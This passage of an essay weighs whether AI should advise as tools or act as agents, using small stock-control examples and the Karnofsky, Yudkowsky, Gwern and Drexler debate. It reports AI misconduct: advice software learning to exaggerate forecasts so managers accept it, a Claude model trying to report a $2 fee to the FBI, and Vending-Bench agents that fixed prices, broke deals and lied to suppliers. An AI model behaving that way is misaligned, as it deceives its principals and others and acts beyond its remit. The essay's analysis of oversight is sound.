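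By this definition, Howard's solver, which prints a policy, is a tool. The shop's table becomes an agent once someone connects it to the supplier's ordering system, although it learns nothing and differs from the solver only in the last instruction.

Karnofsky's case depends on four independent claims. Programmers must be able to separate the calculation from the action. A person must be able to judge what the program displays. The program must not favour advice because people are likely to accept it. And people must be content to keep using the program as a tool when they could let it act. The first claim is easy to grant for an MDP, since policy iteration finishes before anyone acts, but the other three are harder to defend.

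One objection was that a program may need more data, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool can recommend collecting it. For example, a solver could suggest that the toymaker advertise for ten weeks as an experiment, and the toymaker could refuse. Others objected that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's theory of safe goals, so the remedy was better security.

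### Can the manager check the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "it only makes suggestions" sounds safe in English but leaves out the program that has to produce the suggestions. A planner for hard problems cannot score every possible action, so it has to search, and what it finds depends on the search method as well as the goal.

Explaining the result may be just as hard. A chess computer's only justification for a pawn move is the billions of positions it examined. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, doctors cannot check for themselves whether the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Requiring the planner to keep its users accurately informed creates another problem, since it could meet that requirement by making gloomy predictions that come true because people believe them.

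Howard's method answers the first part of this objection fairly well. Finding the best policy may take many rounds, but anyone given the policy, its gain and its relative values can check it in one, by scoring every action in every state and confirming that none scores higher than the recommended one. The toymaker needs four short sums and Howard's car owner needs 1,640, which is tedious but possible, so neither has to trust the solver.

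This check doesn't show whether the model is right about the world, which is nearly all the difficulty in the cancer example.

A manager can still notice an answer that looks absurd. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method, tried to plan his own diet by linear programming and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. As he recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990), it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar a day. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Because the computer only advised, each mistake led only to some embarrassment and another run. These mistakes were easy to catch, but he would probably have missed a diet with a third too much salt.

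Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. Drivers, for example, follow directions they would have questioned ten years earlier. A summary may also leave out a drawback that matters to the user, or describe the recommendation in the most attractive way.

This can happen without any intention to deceive, if the designer scores advice by the results of giving it. Suppose the small shop has an empty shelf in month two, when ordering two items is worth 2 and ordering none is worth 0. The manager follows a frank recommendation to order two 60 per cent of the time, but follows one with an exaggerated profit forecast 90 per cent of the time. Frank advice therefore earns 1.2 on average, and exaggerated advice earns 1.8. Software that learns from the shop's actual profit will learn to exaggerate, even though it never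 places an order.

The designer can avoid this by scoring each order by its expected profit if the manager places it. The score is then 2, however the software words its advice. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the same distinction, but warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. Karnofsky's tool therefore avoids this fault only if its designer chooses the right score, and a company that earns money when people accept its recommendations may prefer the other score.

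Advice can also change the world when enough people take it. Gwern points out that route planners send so many drivers down the same streets that they alter the traffic they are predicting, sometimes for the worse. Each driver freely accepts a sensible suggestion, much like each customer who joins Naor's queue, but the combined effect can be bad for everyone, and no driver could discover this from a single route.

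### What it costs to wait for approval

Gwern doubts that people would leave capable software as a tool for long. If a person's approval takes a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If approval takes half the time, for example, the process can at most double in speed. Waiting for approval would be crippling in high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second, but a shop that orders once a month can easily wait a few hours.

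The number of decisions can matter more than their speed. In the 1950s, the US Navy's aviation supply office stocked 250,000 items. A manager who spent one minute approving the order for each item would need about two years of full-time work to approve them all once. A two-bin system made this unnecessary, because someone in authority approved a reorder point and a maximum stock, and storekeepers placed the orders.

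Gwern also argues that human approval eventually stops being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games. The evidence from business is more mixed. A chess computer has the whole position, but the auto parts chain's software lacked the information that manufacturers gave the buyers about new parts, and there the buyers' overrides raised profits.

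Gwern's prediction that people would prefer software that acts for them to software that only advises them has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies now deliberately build agents because their customers want them.

Drexler accepts part of this argument. He expects advanced AI to consist mainly of services with limited tasks, such as translation or engineering design, with agents as one kind of product among many. For *tactical* decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, he expects competition to put software in direct control. *Strategic* decisions are less urgent, have higher stakes and often lack a clear criterion. He argues that people can benefit from the software in these decisions without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Someone in a hurry could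 still choose quickly among those options.

Drexler's example of a slow decision that allows fast action is American nuclear strategy, which officials revise over years but which provides for immediate retaliation. The manager can likewise spend a month studying an MDP policy that a clerk or a computer can then apply in a second. Under Karnofsky's distinction, the connected table is an agent, but an owner who has read and approved all twelve entries has already made the decisions that matter. The danger is in circumstances the table doesn't cover, such as the shop closing early.

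Drexler also wants software to present several options with different costs and risks, not a single best answer. The shop's solver recommends ordering three items in month one, for an expected profit of 4.19. Ordering two would earn only 0.06 less and require 8 in cash instead of 10. A manager who is short of cash would want to know that, and the solver had to calculate both expected profits anyway. But whoever chooses which options to list still has a lot of influence over the decision.

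Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. That seems likely for the decisions they recognise as strategic. But a change in thousands of small orders can commit a company to a new line of business without anyone asking its board.

### Must software act in order to learn?

Gwern's other argument is that acting makes software more capable, even at tasks that look like pure prediction. A record of random movements by a robot arm would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program could learn little from it. But a program that controls the arm can adjust a movement that nearly worked and try again. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, but it became better than any human by playing against itself.

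Gwern adds a short proof that an agent, given enough data, should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to only communicate. The condition about data is necessary because the agent first has to learn when acting is worthwhile, which could take the toymaker's software years.

Learning sometimes requires much less action, as in stock control. The number of customers who want a product usually doesn't depend on how many are in the storeroom, so a record of past demand can be used to calculate what any ordering policy would have earned. Suppose customers asked the small shop for one item in the first month, two in the second and none in the third. Ordering three items at the start and nothing later would have earned 9, while ordering two would have earned 5. The shop can compare these without trying both, but it can't use a record of weeks without advertising to work out what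 advertising would have earned.

Researchers at Amazon used this fact in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). They turned the company's historical data into a simulator with random delivery times, customers who leave when a product is out of stock, and demand that is correlated from week to week. They then trained a neural network by calculating how small changes in its orders would have changed profits. The network did better than both general-purpose reinforcement learning and a standard rule that plans one period at a time, in simulation and in real use.

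Other retailers followed. At the Chinese company JD.com, researchers trained a network to imitate the orders that would have been best in hindsight. In a field experiment published in 2023, it reduced both storage and shortage costs compared with the company's existing method. *DeepStock* (2025) reports that Alibaba had put learned ordering policies into full use on Tmall, its shopping site. Ordinary learning methods had been very sensitive to their settings. The researchers got better results by having the policy set a target stock level and order enough to reach it, an idea from classical stock control.

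In all three cases the software could learn from records before it controlled any orders, so the evidence counts against a general rule that tools must be worse learners. It doesn't help Karnofsky much on the question of checking, because a manager can see whether a target of 40 boxes looks reasonable but can't read the network's reasons for it. The records also have gaps. A shop that ran out of stock may not know how many more customers came, and a policy that places much larger orders than before may cause delays that don't appear in any supplier's records.

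The software's own recommendations can also shift the boundary. The essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for many goals is to use the most capable resource available, which may be the planning software itself. If asked for the cheapest way to keep shelves full, the software might recommend that the owner connect it to the supplier. Howard's solver can't do this because it chooses only from the actions the analyst listed, whereas a language model can suggest anything that can be put into words.

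### Language models as shopkeepers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, put a language model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was called Claudius. According to its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it owned a vending machine and should make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it should not order much more than would fit, about 30 of each product.

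This resembles the inventory problem that Arrow, Harris and Marschak studied, but Claudius had far more freedom than their storekeeper. According to The Decoder, it chose products, set prices, searched the web, wrote to suppliers and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs handled the goods.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, and started taking advance orders. But it sold some goods below cost and gave too many discounts. Staff persuaded it to sell them novelty tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their price. A reorder rule can contain wrong numbers, but customers can't persuade it to give a discount. Claudius lost money overall and at one point became confused about its own identity.

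The second phase went better. Claudius ran on the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and it gained shops in New York and London and software for keeping customer records. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the system and that it made legal mistakes. The models, tools and locations all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

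A similar kiosk at a newspaper's offices had two agents, one to run it and one to act as chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The chief executive agent didn't prevent the purchases, but the starting balance limited the loss.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which makes it easier to compare models. In an early run, a Claude model tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The second version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and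 Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

In the summer of 2026 Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under false names, and began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would share a busy street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate because Opus 5 had rivals on the same street. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

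The news aggregator Distill Intelligence lists a similar result from another test, in which a different Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still earned less than expected. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of physical shops. One agent, Mona, made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity.

The score counts only money and doesn't penalise lying or price-fixing, so these agents had the same problem as the shop without a holding cost. But the consequences of leaving something out depend on what the software can do. The shop's connected table can at worst waste 10 a month on an order. A program that can write emails can also make promises, break them and commit its owner to an illegal agreement. Having a person approve messages would have been valuable here, because a manager who read a plan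 to fix prices with rivals and then cheat them would have had good reason to refuse it.

These trials support Gwern's view that businesses will find agents worth having, since the office shops went from losses to mostly profitable weeks. They don't measure what a human adviser or approver would have been worth, because no trial described here included a second shop where the same model only made recommendations. They also do little to settle the disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Opus 5 reportedly lied to rivals and suppliers in a simulation, which doesn't show whether a much more capable planner would mislead the manager it advises.

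### When software takes the analyst's place

Software can now do the analyst's work in addition to the shopkeeper's. The manager describes the problem in ordinary language, and a language model writes the decisions, the constraints and the objective, along with the code that a conventional solver needs. The solver then computes the answer as before. This removes one of the main obstacles to using these methods, the shortage of people who can turn a business problem into equations.

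Early results depended heavily on the type of problem. The 2024 paper on ORLM, a small language model trained for this purpose, reported that the model solved about 86 per cent of a set of short, textbook-like exercises but only 38 per cent of a set of problems from industry. The best language models have become much stronger since then, so these figures are out of date. A survey in 2025 also found surprisingly many errors in the standard collections of test problems.

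Such tests usually run the model's code and compare the result with a reference answer. If a language model left out the small shop's holding cost, its code would predict a profit of 10.25 when the shelf starts empty. The reference answer is 4.19, so the test would catch the mistake. A real manager has no reference answer and sees only the forecast of 10.25, perhaps with a fluent explanation.

The manager could ask for something easier to judge, such as a list of every cost in the model, or the software's recommendation in a case the manager knows well. A recommendation like "Order two more when one is already on the shelf" is a better clue to the missing cost than any part of the code. Karnofsky wanted tools to display something close to this.

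Strictly speaking, a program that writes the model only advises, but it may have more influence than one that places orders. Somebody has approved the objective behind the connected table, at least in principle, while a language model that formulates the problem may set the objective based on a vague sentence, such as "keep our customers happy without wasting money". RAND's reviewer joked in 1953 that the analyst leaves the executive only the task of telling a larger number from a smaller one, and an executive who uses this software may not meet an analyst at all.

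### Which questions to leave to people

Benjamin Recht, who teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, discusses the choice of objective in *The Irrational Decision* (2026), a history of the belief that mathematics can make better decisions than people. Kun (2026), in a critical review, summarises Recht's test for when a problem suits optimisation. The objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and someone must be able to write the problem as an optimisation. On this account, other decisions should rest on values and experience, and people should keep the power to change the rules.

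One of Recht's examples is the search for the cheapest adequate diet in the United States during the Great Depression. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* gives the answer as flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, at less than $40 a year. Recht told the BCG Henderson Institute that nobody would call this a diet, and that it is very hard to write down all the rules one wants such a calculation to satisfy. The model could have included taste as a constraint, so the problem is incomplete specification.

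A town that can afford a playground or a fire station, but not both, has a different problem. Parents and shopkeepers may understand all the consequences and still disagree. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a favourable review by a friend of Recht's, quotes him as saying "we can't optimize a trade-off". Bultheel (2026), reviewing the book for the Mathematical Association of America, reports Recht's conclusion that people cannot optimise when they can't agree on a single goal or can't quantify it.

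Optimisation can still help with such a choice by showing what each option costs. In the earlier example of 1,000 miles of road, having 100 fewer miles in poor condition would cost another $1 million a year. The linear programme can't determine whether that is worth paying, but a committee can debate it more usefully with the figure. Arizona's highway department set standards for its roads, and the solver found the cheapest way to meet them.

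Kun agrees with much of this but thinks computers play only a minor part in the book. Recht mainly criticises things like rigid medical rules and policies drawn from behavioural economics, and Kun points out that officials could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. Apart from a short discussion of self-driving cars, the book has few current examples of automated decisions. Kun would have liked more examples, such as software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

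Kun also doubts that passing Recht's test is enough. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a computer, have clear and measurable aims such as speed and low memory use, but their designers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because optimising the whole program at once would take too long.

The pencil-and-paper objection is fair, and it also applies to the debate over tools and agents. A committee can adopt a bad objective from a printed report, and thousands of people may then have to live with the result even though no software has acted. Requiring a person to approve each decision wouldn't help them if that person accepted the objective without question.

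Meeting Recht's demand that people keep the power to change the rules depends more on whether the software acts, because connected software keeps ordering until somebody stops it. A designer can make stopping it easier with a spending limit, a delay before each order and a named person who can cancel the order.
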